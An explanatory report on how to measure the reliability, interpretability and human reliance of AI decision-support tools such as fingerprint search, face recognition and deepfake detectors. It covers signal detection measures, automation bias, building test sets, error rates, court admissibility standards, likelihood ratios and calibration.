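# Measuring reliability, interpretability and human reliance for AI decision-support systems

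## The tools, the tasks and the three things to measure

An AI decision-support system is software that advises a person on a decision but leaves the decision to them. Doctors use such systems when they read scans, and forensic laboratories use them to compare fingerprints or faces. The advice can be a label, a score, a ranked list, a marked region of an image or an explanation. Assessing such a system involves more than testing the software, because the result also depends on what the person does with the advice, and even accurate advice doesn't help if the person ignores it.

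A fingerprint search system compares a mark from a crime scene with a database and returns a ranked list of the most similar prints. A trained examiner then compares the mark with these candidates and decides whether any of them came from the same finger. After a terrorist attack in Madrid killed nearly 200 people in March 2004, the FBI's system returned 20 candidates for a partial mark on a plastic bag. As Hefetz (2025) recounts in *Evaluating bias in forensic evidence*, three FBI experts attributed the mark to one of the candidates, the American lawyer Brandon Mayfield, and an examiner whom the court had appointed for the defence agreed. Mayfield was in custody for two weeks before the FBI withdrew the identification, because Spanish police had traced the mark to another man. The software had only listed Mayfield's print as one of 20 similar ones. Examiners can also miss the true source,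 a mistake that gets less attention but can leave an offender free.

A face-recognition system scores how alike two photographs are, and an examiner or detective decides whether they show the same person. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams and held him for 30 hours after such a system wrongly linked him to a shop theft.

A deepfake detector returns a probability, say 0.87, that a recording is synthetic or manipulated. A person, perhaps a journalist with a deadline or an examiner preparing evidence for a court, then decides whether to accept the recording as genuine. If they accept a fake, they add an event that never happened to the record. Rejecting a genuine recording discards true evidence and may make the witness who supplied it appear to be lying.

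The deepfake detector is used for a detection task, which means deciding whether something is present in an item. Fingerprint and face examinations are comparison tasks, where the question is whether two items come from the same source. Scoring the tool or the examiner on either task requires ground truth, which is the correct answer to each test case, known independently of the tool and the examiner.

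### Reliability, interpretability and reliance

Reliability is how far people can depend on a tool's output. Interpretability is how well a person can understand why the tool gave that output and predict what it will do next. Reliance is the observable use of the tool's advice in a decision. A tool can be reliable but hard to understand, and people may not use its advice even when it is both reliable and understandable.

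A face-recognition network might be accurate but opaque, judging 99 of 100 test pairs correctly while nobody, including its makers, can say what in the two faces produced a given score. The opacity starts to matter when the network errs. Hefetz objects that in the Williams case, no outsider could review or challenge the process behind the match.

Suppose a deepfake detector's only rule is to flag any video in which the speaker goes ten seconds without blinking. Anyone can see why it flagged a clip and predict which clips it will flag next, but it will miss every fake in which the speaker blinks more often. People produced clear but wrong analyses long before computers did. In 1894 Alphonse Bertillon, who headed the identification bureau of the Paris police, testified that the officer Alfred Dreyfus had written a treasonable note and made his own handwriting look like a forgery. The theory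 was easy to state and the judges adopted it, but Dreyfus had not written the note.

People sometimes ignore good tools. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See) cites paper mills where some operators rejected the automatic controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit. *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (Pearson, Dror and colleagues, 2026) mentions a more recent case in face matching, where people using a simulated recognition system did worse than the system alone because they overturned correct answers and let mistakes stand.

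More reliance is not always better, so the usual goal is appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, find that researchers still define it in different ways. Under one definition, a person relies appropriately by following advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Accepting wrong advice is over-reliance, and rejecting right advice is under-reliance. Another definition is following advice that is more likely to be right than one's own judgement. For example, an examiner who is right 80% of the time might follow a tool that is right 95% of the time, on a case where the tool is wrong but there is no sign of the error. This is over-reliance under the first definition but appropriate reliance under the second, because the tool was more likely to be right than the examiner.

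In psychometrics, the science of psychological tests, "reliability" means consistency, which does not guarantee correctness. A bathroom scale that always shows three kilograms too many is perfectly reliable. Pearson and colleagues encountered this problem with a 17-item questionnaire on trust in other people. Its internal consistency was 0.89 out of a maximum of 1, which they call excellent, but further analysis showed that the items did not all measure the same thing, so they used only four of them.

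In court, "reliability" is closer to what psychologists call validity, which is whether a method shows what its users claim it shows. The US Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision tied the reliability of scientific evidence to scientific validity. Engineers often mean something simpler. When Skitka describes a cockpit aid as "94% reliable" in *Automation*, a report to NASA, she means that it prompted its users on 94 of 100 events. In this report, reliability covers accuracy, consistency, robustness (whether performance survives a change such as heavy video compression) and calibration (whether about 87% of the cases the tool scores at 0.87 turn out to be fakes).

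### Hits, false alarms and leanings

Suppose a judge (a person, a tool or both together) sorts videos into fake and genuine. Calling a fake "fake" is a hit, and calling it "genuine" is a miss. Calling a genuine video "fake" is a false alarm, and calling it "genuine" is a correct rejection. The hit rate is the share of fakes the judge catches, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine videos the judge wrongly flags. Doctors call the hit rate "sensitivity" and call one minus the false-alarm rate "specificity". In a comparison task, "same source" usually takes the place of "fake".

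The base rate is the share of fakes among all the videos. "Percent correct" means little without it. If one video in a hundred is fake, a judge who calls every video genuine is right 99% of the time but catches no fakes.

A high hit rate can also come from two quite different places. The judge may be good at telling fakes from genuine videos, or may simply say "fake" a lot. Signal detection theory separates the two. It supposes that each video gives the judge some amount of evidence of fakery, that the amounts for fakes and for genuine videos form two bell curves of equal width, and that the judge says "fake" whenever the evidence passes a cutoff. The sensitivity index d′ is the distance between the centres of the curves, in standard deviations. The criterion c is the position of the cutoff relative to the midpoint between them. With H for the hit rate and F for the false-alarm rate:

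d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a proportion p of the area below it, so z(0.50) is 0. A d′ of 0 means the judge cannot tell fake from genuine. The judge leans towards answering "fake" when c is negative and "genuine" when c is positive.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| z(H) | 0.84 | 1.28 |
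| z(F) | −0.84 | −0.25 |
| d′ | 1.68 | 1.53 |
| c | 0 | −0.51 |

Judge B catches more fakes than Judge A because Judge B is more inclined to call videos fake, but Judge B is slightly worse at telling fakes from genuine videos. Under the model, if Judge A called videos fake often enough to reach a hit rate of 0.90, Judge A's false-alarm rate would be about 0.34, compared with 0.40 for Judge B.

Judge B can still be the better choice in some settings. Among 1,000 videos of which 100 are fake, Judge A catches 80 fakes and wrongly flags 180 genuine videos, while Judge B catches 90 and wrongly flags 360. If those are the only two options, Judge B is better only where a missed fake does more than 18 times as much harm as a false alarm. The share of flags that are correct also depends on the base rate. Here, 31% of Judge A's 260 flags are correct. With 500 fakes in the thousand, 80% would be correct,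 and with ten fakes only about 4%, although d′ and c would not change.

The meaning of d′ and c depends on what a study counts as a hit. Pearson and colleagues showed 295 people 80 faces, half real and half synthetic, each with guidance on whether it was real. The guidance supposedly came from an AI or a person and was wrong half the time. The study defined a hit as a correct answer after correct guidance, and a false alarm as a wrong answer after wrong guidance. Participants had followed the guidance in both cases, so the reported d′ of 0.90 and c of −0.28 seem to describe how well people told good guidance from bad and how far they leaned towards following it. The averages fit this interpretation. Participants followed correct guidance on 30.3 of 40 faces and wrong guidance on 17.3 of 40, and these proportions give a d′ of 0.87 and a c of −0.26. Pearson and colleagues instead read the negative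 c as a leaning towards the answer "real".

### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

False alarms also lead people to ignore warnings. Writing in 1997 about automation in general, Parasuraman and Riley called the neglect of automation "disuse" and over-reliance on it "misuse". They wrote that false alarms commonly cause disuse, often because designers set the trade-off between false alarms and misses without considering the base rate.

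Both ideas grew out of work on cockpits and industrial plants, where automation had turned operators into supervisors. In *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, Lee (1992) had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant in which they could operate three controls themselves or hand them to the computer. Their trust in the computer, their confidence in their own manual skill and each person's standing bias together accounted for 61% to 87% of the variation in how much they used the automatic controls. Lee and See cite the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* as an example of misuse. Its navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground.

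Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's output over one's own judgement or other evidence. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, studies it in airline-type cockpits with electronic displays and describes it as using automated cues in place of a vigilant search for information. It produces omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong directive without checking it or despite evidence against it.

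Skitka measured both with 80 students in a simulated flight task. They tracked a target, watched gauges and responded to 100 events. Half had an aid that prompted them, and they knew it could fail but the gauges were always right. On six events the aid gave no prompt, and students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, against 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed 3.92 of these directives on average. Only one student followed none.

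The participants in Skitka's experiment were students, but pilots may also be susceptible. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine in response to a false fire message, although the experimenters had reminded them of five other indicators of fire. A tool can induce automation bias and still improve overall performance. In Skitka's experiment, students with the aid gave 88.7 correct responses over all 100 events, against 83.7 for those without it.

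The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is a reluctance to use an algorithm even where it outperforms people. Earlier research on cockpit and plant automation described a similar tendency as disuse, but the term "algorithm aversion" comes from research on forecasting. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found that people were less willing to use a statistical forecaster after watching it perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They suggest that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Other experiments have found that people prefer algorithmic advice, particularly when they lack expertise in the subject. *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (2026) surveys this work and concludes that resistance to AI advice is not universal and changes with the task, the user's expertise and the errors the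 user has seen. An assessor therefore can't assume that a given group of examiners will favour or resist AI advice.

### Trust is not reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is a behaviour. Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person could be harmed. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape trust, which shapes the intention to use it, but people act on that intention only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic system but have no time to switch it on. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may also have to rely on a system they distrust. In *Trust and Reliance in XAI*, Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues (2022) argue that questionnaires are suited to measuring trust and records of behaviour to measuring reliance. They cite an experiment in which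 people rated some aids as more trustworthy than others but relied on all of them equally.

Skitka's students illustrate the same point. They underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its directives were correct when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed roughly two thirds of the wrong ones. Even asking people what they did with the advice can be misleading. In Pearson and colleagues' study, participants who said they had always used the guidance agreed with it on only about 50 of the 80 faces.

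## Building a test set and measuring the tool's error rates

A tool's error rate depends on the cases it is tested on and may be much higher or lower on a different set. Most of the effort in measuring errors therefore goes into building the test set. Two published tests, one of people and one of software, illustrate this work. In *Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), from the FBI Laboratory and the research organisation Noblis, gave pairs of fingerprints to 169 examiners. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) ran deepfake detectors on videos, recordings and images that people had come across in 2024 and suspected of being fake.

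### Choosing the cases

The assessor first writes down the question and the population of cases it concerns. "Can this detector spot fakes?" is too vague because it doesn't define a fake. Chandra and colleagues counted anything that AI had generated or manipulated as fake, so a dubbed video counted as real unless AI had altered the speaker's lips to fit the new words. They also left out images and videos without realistic human faces, so their results don't extend to a faked photograph of an empty street.

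Ulery and colleagues couldn't draw a random sample of fingerprint examiners in the United States because nobody has a complete list of them, so they worked mostly with volunteers. The participants had a median of ten years' experience, and less experienced examiners may make more errors.

The next step is to establish ground truth, which fingerprint researchers can do by collecting the prints themselves. Ulery and colleagues used 356 latent prints (marks like those left by accident at a crime scene) from 165 fingers of 21 people. They combined these with 484 exemplars (prints taken deliberately from a known person) to make 744 pairs. The two prints came from the same finger in 520 "mated" pairs and from different fingers in 224 "nonmated" pairs.

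Researchers can also make their own deepfakes, so that they know the labels are correct, but the material is then artificial. Chandra and colleagues wanted real-world material, so seven people had to determine whether each item was real or fake. They traced original sources, read fact-checkers' articles and looked for signs such as lips out of step with the sound. They dropped any item they couldn't classify, which probably removed some of the hardest cases. When the team's leader relabelled a tenth of the items, the new label differed from the first for 6.6% of videos, 7.9% of audio clips and 9% of images.

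Another problem is that the audio labels depend partly on existing detectors, as Chandra and colleagues acknowledge. Where the labellers could not trace a clip's source, they called it fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors also flagged it. Commercial detectors did particularly well on the audio test, partly because the labellers had used detectors of the same kind.

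Test builders also need to choose deliberately how difficult the cases are. Two fingerprints picked at random usually look different, so a test made of such pairs would produce very few false identifications. Ulery and colleagues took their nonmated pairs from searches of an FBI database covering 580 million fingers, so the wrong print was often a close lookalike, as Brandon Mayfield's was in the Madrid case.

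The test's base rate doesn't have to match the base rate in use, because hit rates are calculated only from fakes and false-alarm rates only from genuine items. Other scores do depend on the mix. After Chandra and colleagues further trained an image detector called UFD on part of their collection, it called every image fake. Its accuracy was 63%, the share of fakes in the test. Even so, its F1 score, a popular measure that combines the hit rate with the share of flags that are correct, was 0.77, the highest among the three open-source image detectors.

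The test items also have to be new to the tool. A detector that saw a clip in training may score well on it from memory. A detector can also rely on accidental patterns in how someone assembled the collection. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) describes this problem in GenImage, a benchmark of millions of images, where detectors could use differences in compression and resolution as a shortcut. To prevent leaks between training and test data, an assessor can remove duplicates, keep all the material from one speaker or one image generator on the same side of the split, and hide the test set from the vendor.

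Finally, the assessor fixes the tool's cutoff, or decision threshold. Trying many thresholds on the test set and reporting the best one makes the tool look better than it is. A threshold can also fail when the material changes. On its developers' test data, the original UFD caught 67% of the fakes, and 95% of its flags were correct. On the 2024 material, it flagged nearly everything, so it caught 99.9% of the fakes, but only 63% of its flags were correct.

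### Error rates and the ROC curve

Each threshold gives a hit rate and a false-alarm rate. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these two rates for every threshold, with the false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis and the hit rate on the vertical axis. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine item. It is 1 for a perfect detector and 0.5 for one that scores items at random.

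The AUC is useful for comparing detectors before anyone has chosen a threshold, but it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. Judge A, who caught 80% of fakes with a false-alarm rate of 20%, has a seemingly good AUC of about 0.88 under the bell-curve model. But a platform that checks millions of genuine videos might tolerate a false-alarm rate of only 1%, at which Judge A would catch about 26% of the fakes. The AUC also doesn't depend on the size of the scores. If a developer halved every score, the detector's AUC would stay the same, but its calibration would change completely.

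Error rates at a fixed threshold describe what users will experience, but not what would happen if the threshold moved. An assessor judging a tool for a particular use needs both rates at the threshold its users will apply. The curve around that point then shows how many hits they would lose with a stricter threshold.

### No errors in 300 trials

Suppose a face-comparison tool makes no false matches on 300 nonmated pairs. Its true false-match rate could still be about 1%. If the rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of getting through all 300 without an error is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

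(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If the tool makes no errors in testing, the 95% upper confidence bound on its error rate is approximately three divided by the number of trials. The assessor would need about 3,000 trials without an error to bring the bound down to 0.1%.

Independence is a strong assumption when the same people or fingers appear many times. Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, had 173 examiners make 8,640 comparisons of bullets and cartridge cases, and a small number of examiners made most of the errors. They therefore used a statistical model that lets each examiner have a different error rate. They estimated a false-positive rate of 0.656% for bullets, with a 95% interval from 0.305% to 1.42%. More comparisons by the same few examiners would do little to narrow such an interval.

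Even exact error rates can mislead someone who forgets the base rate. Suppose a deepfake detector has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, and 1% of the videos it checks are fake. Among 100,000 videos, the results would be:

| | Fake | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 900 | 4,950 | 5,850 |
| Not flagged | 100 | 94,050 | 94,150 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Only 900 of the 5,850 flags, about 15%, are correct. The detector is wrong on 5% of genuine videos, but genuine videos outnumber fakes 99 to 1. For half of its flags to be correct at the same sensitivity, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9%.

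The best commercial image detector in the test by Chandra and colleagues had a much lower false-alarm rate, and 99% of its flags were correct. But about 63% of the test images were fake. If 1% had been fake and the detector had kept the same hit and false-alarm rates, only around 30% to 55% of its flags would have been correct. The range is wide because the 99% is rounded, and small differences in that figure change the result a lot when fakes are rare.

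### The FBI/Noblis fingerprint test

The 2011 fingerprint test is a "black-box" study, meaning the researchers recorded the examiners' answers without trying to find out how they reached them. The same design can test software, an examiner alone, or an examiner with a tool.

Each examiner received about 100 pairs, randomly selected from the 744. The latent print appeared first, and the examiner decided whether it was good enough to compare. If so, the exemplar appeared, and the examiner chose between individualization (same source), exclusion (different sources) and inconclusive. A false positive was an individualization of a nonmated pair, and a false negative was an exclusion of a mated pair. Examiners judged the latent print to be of no value in 23% of their 17,121 decisions.

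The examiners made six false positives in 4,083 comparisons of nonmated pairs, a rate of about 0.15%, which Ulery and colleagues round to 0.1%. If the comparisons were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.05% to 0.3%. False negatives were far more common, at 7.5% of comparisons of mated pairs, and 85% of the examiners made at least one. Ulery and colleagues attribute part of this difference to a professional culture that treats a false identification as the worse mistake. An exclusion also usually requires less information than an individualization.

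Errors can be concentrated in conditions that an average error rate doesn't show. Four of the five latent prints that led to false positives came from a galvanised metal surface, compared with 18% of the latents in nonmated pairs. Processing had turned many of the images from this surface partly or wholly into negatives, with light ridges where an examiner expects dark ones. Examiners' false-positive rate on such prints may be well above the 0.15% average, but six false positives are too few to estimate it.

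No two examiners made the same false positive, so a second examiner working without knowledge of the first answer would probably have caught each one. The same check would have missed some false negatives. On one mated pair with a badly distorted exemplar, 15 of 18 examiners wrongly excluded the match and none got it right.

The examiners knew they were taking a test, which may have made them more careful. They also worked without the consultation and verification that a laboratory would normally add, which would have let through errors that a laboratory might catch. The rate at which false identifications reach a court could therefore be higher or lower than 0.15%.

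### Counting inconclusive answers

"Inconclusive" is never the ground truth of a test pair, because the two items either share a source or don't. Researchers disagree about how to count it, and the choice can change an error rate considerably. In a later study, 86 handwriting examiners made 3,713 decisions about pairs of samples by different writers. They wrongly attributed both samples to the same writer 114 times and answered "inconclusive" 547 times.

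| Treatment of inconclusive answers | Calculation | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Keep them in the total, but not as errors | 114 / 3,713 | 3.1% |
| Leave them out altogether | 114 / 3,166 | 3.6% |
| Count them as errors | 661 / 3,713 | 17.8% |

The study's published error rate was 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objects that this figure treats inconclusive answers as correct, and he prefers 3.6%. In *Reply to Kukucka*, Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022) answer that inconclusive answers don't count as correct either, since they also lower the true-positive and true-negative rates. They had already reported the 3.6% figure, among several others.

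The 3.1% is the chance that an examiner who receives a nonmated pair will wrongly implicate someone, while the 3.6% is the chance that an examiner who commits to an answer on such a pair is wrong. The gap is small here but grows as examiners call more pairs inconclusive. An examiner who calls 90 of 100 nonmated pairs inconclusive and gets one of the other ten wrong has an error rate of 1% by the first method and 10% by the second.

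Some critics would count inconclusives as errors, because otherwise an examiner can pass a test by declining every hard item. This is a fair worry about tests, but a smudged print may not contain enough information to make a definite answer more than a guess. Ulery and colleagues point out that no absolute standard exists for when the information is sufficient, and the best available guide is what most examiners decide about the same pair of prints. Calling 17.8% a false-positive rate would also be odd, since most of the answers counted in it implicated nobody.

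Kukucka and Hicklin's group also disagree about how to count answers that expressed less than full certainty. The 114 includes only definite attributions to the wrong writer, and Kukucka would add those in which the examiner said "probably". Hicklin and colleagues reply that examiners use these grades to convey different strengths of evidence, both in casework and in the study. Publishing the number of each kind of answer, separately for mated and nonmated pairs, lets readers calculate whichever rate they need.

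The same problem occurs in software tests. Some deepfake detectors fail to process a file, for example because they can't find a face in enough frames. When Chandra and colleagues calculated a detector's scores, they left out the files it failed to process, which is equivalent to leaving out inconclusives. A detector that fails to process difficult files can then look better than one that classifies them.

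### Getting the same answer again

Repeatability is how often the same examiner or tool gives the same answer to the same item. Reproducibility is how often different examiners, or different laboratories using the same tool, agree. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 of the fingerprint examiners on 25 of their earlier pairs after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their individualizations and 90.1% of their exclusions, and most of the changed answers became inconclusive.

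In the retest, the examiners repeated 30% of their false negatives but none of their four false positives. Four is a small number, but the result suggests that false positives are more often lapses than stable misreadings of a print. Agreement was very high on some pairs of prints and very low on others, and Ulery and colleagues attribute much of this variation to forcing borderline cases into fixed categories.

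A detector with no random steps gives the same file the same score every time, so perfect repeatability is little evidence of accuracy. The score can still change if the vendor updates the software or someone re-saves the video in another format. Chandra and colleagues tested the commercial versions available in December 2024, and a laboratory using a later version cannot assume that the results still apply. The assessor should record the version number and repeat the test after an update.

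### Deepfake detectors outside the laboratory

The simplest test of robustness is to run the same items through the tool before and after a change such as heavy compression, so that any difference in the results must come from that change. Using items collected from social media is a broader test, because the generators, languages, subjects and file quality may all differ from the training data at once.

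Chandra and colleagues assembled 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images from 88 websites. Most of the detectors they tried had done extremely well on older collections:

| Open-source detector | Medium | AUC on its developers' test data | AUC on the 2024 material | AUC after further training on part of the 2024 material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenConViT | Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
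| AASIST | Audio | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| P3 | Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| NPR | Image | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 |

Chandra and colleagues report that AUC fell by an average of 50% for video, 48% for audio and 45% for images, although the video results in their table give an average fall of about 41%. A detector that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5, so one that starts near 1 and loses half its AUC can no longer tell fakes from genuine items.

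The commercial detectors did better. The best reached an accuracy of 78% on video, 89% on audio and 82% on images. Chandra and colleagues conclude that these detectors fall short of human forensic analysts, whose accuracy they estimate at 90% or more, but they did not test any analysts. They based that estimate on how often their labellers agreed with each other, and two labellers can agree and both be wrong. The labellers could also look up where a video came from, while the detectors had only the file.

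Further training helped with some weaknesses but not with others. GenConViT and another video detector were 21% less accurate on videos that seemed to come from diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, but the gap shrank to 5% after they had trained on such videos. The gap for manipulations outside the face, such as altered objects, grew from 17% to 35% after the extra training. Background music, which people who make fakes often add, also lowered the accuracy of the retrained audio detectors by about 18%.

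In a later study, *Revisiting Simple Baselines for In-The-Wild Deepfake Detection*, Castaneda, So-Tang and Gurung (2025) took the approach behind UFD, the open-source detector that had labeled everything fake, and tuned its training settings better. Its accuracy on the benchmark rose from 63% to 81%, almost matching the best commercial image detector. At least part of the earlier gap between the two therefore came from UFD's training settings rather than its basic design.

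Newer surveys still report large differences in detector scores between datasets. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), one detector scores about 99% on two controlled sets and about 80% on a set of videos from the internet. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* cites a benchmark by the company Sumsub in which simple changes to image quality defeated most open-source detectors. Neither kind of test covers fakes altered to fool a particular detector. *VendorBench-100* (2026) cites studies in which such attacks beat detectors that otherwise performed well, so an assessor who expects determined forgers has to test for these attacks separately.

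### What courts ask for

Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs expert testimony in US federal courts. Under this rule and the *Daubert* decision, the judge must check that the expert used reliable methods and applied them reliably to the case. Thompson, Black and colleagues (2017) note in *Latent Fingerprint Examination* that criminal defendants have had less success challenging prosecutors' forensic evidence than civil defendants have had challenging plaintiffs' scientific evidence.

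In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST) proposed a more specific test for forensic comparison methods. A method has "foundational validity" if empirical studies show that it is repeatable, reproducible and accurate, with measured error rates that suit the intended use. "Validity as applied" means that the examiner in the case was able to use the method reliably and actually did so. For methods that rely on human judgement, PCAST wanted evidence from black-box studies. It accepted the foundational validity of fingerprint examination largely because of the FBI/Noblis study and one other, but warned that false positives were more common than jurors might expect.

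Rule 702 does not clearly apply when a party offers a tool's output without an expert, for instance through a technician who only ran the program. A proposed Rule 707, which the federal Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules published for comment in August 2025, would close this gap by holding such output to the same standard. The committee revised the draft in May 2026 but did not recommend adopting it (Furman, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*). Under the revised text, a party would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Under the accompanying note, judges would consider whether the training data represent the population in the case, whether anyone independent of the developer has evaluated the system, and whether it was validated in circumstances similar enough to the case.

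The rule is not in force. National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the Justice Department considers it unnecessary because Rule 702 already covers such evidence, and that other critics fear it would apply to routine material such as location data. Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026) reports that experts at an October 2026 committee meeting struggled to separate AI-generated conclusions from the ordinary use of software. In November, Overley (2026) wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the wider AI rules project.

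## Checking the tool's stated confidence

Every pair of photographs above the threshold counts equally in an error rate, whether it scored 98 or barely passed. But the examiner sees the 98 and may take it to mean a 98% chance that the photographs show the same person. By itself, the score only means that the tool found these faces more alike than a pair scoring 97. Interpreting it further requires data on how often pairs showing the same person score 98 and how often pairs showing different people do.

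In *A score based likelihood ratio framework for deepfake image identification*, Guo, Li and Tang (2026) used a detector whose scores look like probabilities because they run from 0 to 1. Genuine images mostly scored around 0.4 and fakes around 0.6. Reading 0.6 as a 60% chance that an image is fake would underrate the evidence, because genuine images rarely scored that high.

### From a score to a likelihood ratio

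A likelihood ratio (LR) is how many times more probable the evidence is if two items share a source than if they don't. An LR of 1 favours neither possibility, and an LR below 1 favours different sources. For a deepfake detector, the two possibilities are that the item is fake and that it is genuine.

To turn scores into LRs, the assessor runs the tool on many pairs with known ground truth, fits one curve to the scores of same-source pairs and another to those of different-source pairs, and divides the height of the first curve by the height of the second. Suppose same-source scores form a bell curve centred on 90 and different-source scores form one centred on 60, both with a standard deviation of 10. The division then simplifies to a straight line:

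ln(LR) = 0.3 × score − 22.5

A score of 75, halfway between the two centres, gives an LR of 1. A score of 80 gives about 4.5, and a score of 98 gives about 1,000.

Negroni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores*, tried this method and a more flexible one that lets the data determine the shape of each curve. The flexible method can fit irregular scores better, but it may then assign a lower LR to a higher score. With either method, the pairs used for the conversion must resemble those in the case.

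Commenting on attempts to derive likelihood ratios (LRs) from firearms examiners' conclusions, Morrison (2025) notes that well-calibrated LRs move towards 1 as conditions get harder. A conversion based on a mixture of sharp and blurred photographs may therefore overstate the evidence from a blurred pair. For voices, *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) lists the channel, language, duration, speaking style and recording quality among the conditions to match. Competent assessors may choose different reference data and get different LRs. The US standards agency NIST describes the LR as subjective for this kind of reason.

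### Combining the ratio with the rest of the case

An LR becomes a probability only when someone combines it with the odds before the comparison:

posterior odds = prior odds × LR

Suppose a burglar appears on CCTV, and the tool compares the image with a photograph of a suspect and returns a score of 98, which corresponds to a likelihood ratio (LR) of 1,000. If the other evidence fits the suspect and 10,000 other people equally well, the prior odds that the suspect is the burglar are 1 to 10,000. The posterior odds are then 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. If the other evidence fits only ten other people equally well, the prior odds are 1 to 10 and the posterior odds are 100 to 1, a probability of about 99%, even though the images and the score are the same. Reading an LR of 1,000 as "a one in 1,000 chance that it's someone else" is a mistake that lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

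The mistake is especially dangerous when the suspect came from a database search. With the two bell curves above, about 72 of every million photographs of other people would score 98 or more. *A Fast-Fourier-Transform-Based Dynamic Likelihood Ratio Framework for Controlling False Positives* addresses the same problem in DNA databases by calculating how often unrelated people would exceed a given LR, so that a laboratory can raise its threshold as the number of comparisons grows.

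For a deepfake detector, the base rate sets the prior odds. If a detector is well calibrated on a test set where half of all clips are fake, the prior odds are even, so a score of 0.87 corresponds to a likelihood ratio (LR) of 0.87/0.13, or about 6.7. On a platform where 1% of clips are fake, the same LR gives a probability of about 6% that the clip is fake. Reporting the LR avoids tying the result to one base rate. As Negroni and colleagues explain, it also lets the examiner report the strength of the evidence while the court decides on the prior odds and how serious each kind of mistake would be.

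The *Interpol review of forensic image and video analysis, 2022-2025* describes face examiners moving from "match" to likelihood ratios (LRs), but many still express their conclusions in words. In *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?*, most examiners chose "strong support" for a pair of faces with a calculated LR of about 27. That phrase typically corresponds to an LR between 10,000 and 1,000,000 on the scale of ENFSI, the European network of forensic laboratories.

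### Measures for stated probabilities

To check a tool that gives probabilities, the assessor sorts the test items into bins by stated probability. For each bin, a reliability diagram plots the average stated probability against the share of items that were really fake. The points for a well-calibrated tool lie close to the diagonal. Suppose a detector gives these results on 1,000 clips, half of them fake:

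| Stated probability of "fake" | Clips | Share really fake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 400 | 20% |
| 0.5 | 200 | 50% |
| 0.9 | 400 | 80% |

The detector is overconfident at both ends. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between the two columns of percentages, weighted by the number of clips in each bin:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |share fake in bin k − average stated probability in bin k|

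Here it is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.08. The Brier score works on single clips instead. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability p and the truth y, which is 1 for a fake and 0 for a genuine clip:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (p_i − y_i)²

A perfect tool scores 0 on both measures. The detector's scores can be compared with those of two alternatives:

| Tool | ECE | Brier score |
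|---|---|---|
| The detector above | 0.08 | 0.186 |
| The same detector, with its outputs changed to 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 | 0 | 0.178 |
| A tool that gives every clip 0.5 | 0 | 0.250 |

The last tool always gives the base rate, so it is perfectly calibrated but useless for telling fakes from genuine clips. It has a better ECE than the original detector but the worst Brier score of all the tools, because the Brier score also depends on how well a tool separates fakes from genuine clips. Statisticians split the Brier score into reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty, and *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) relates these three terms to the reliability diagram. Reliability is the squared calibration error, resolution is how far the observed rate in each bin differs from the base rate, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate. For the original detector, the score is 0.008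 − 0.072 + 0.250 = 0.186.

Brier scores from test sets with different base rates aren't comparable because of the uncertainty term. If 1% of clips are fake, a tool that gives every clip a 0.01 probability of being fake has a Brier score of about 0.01, which looks excellent.

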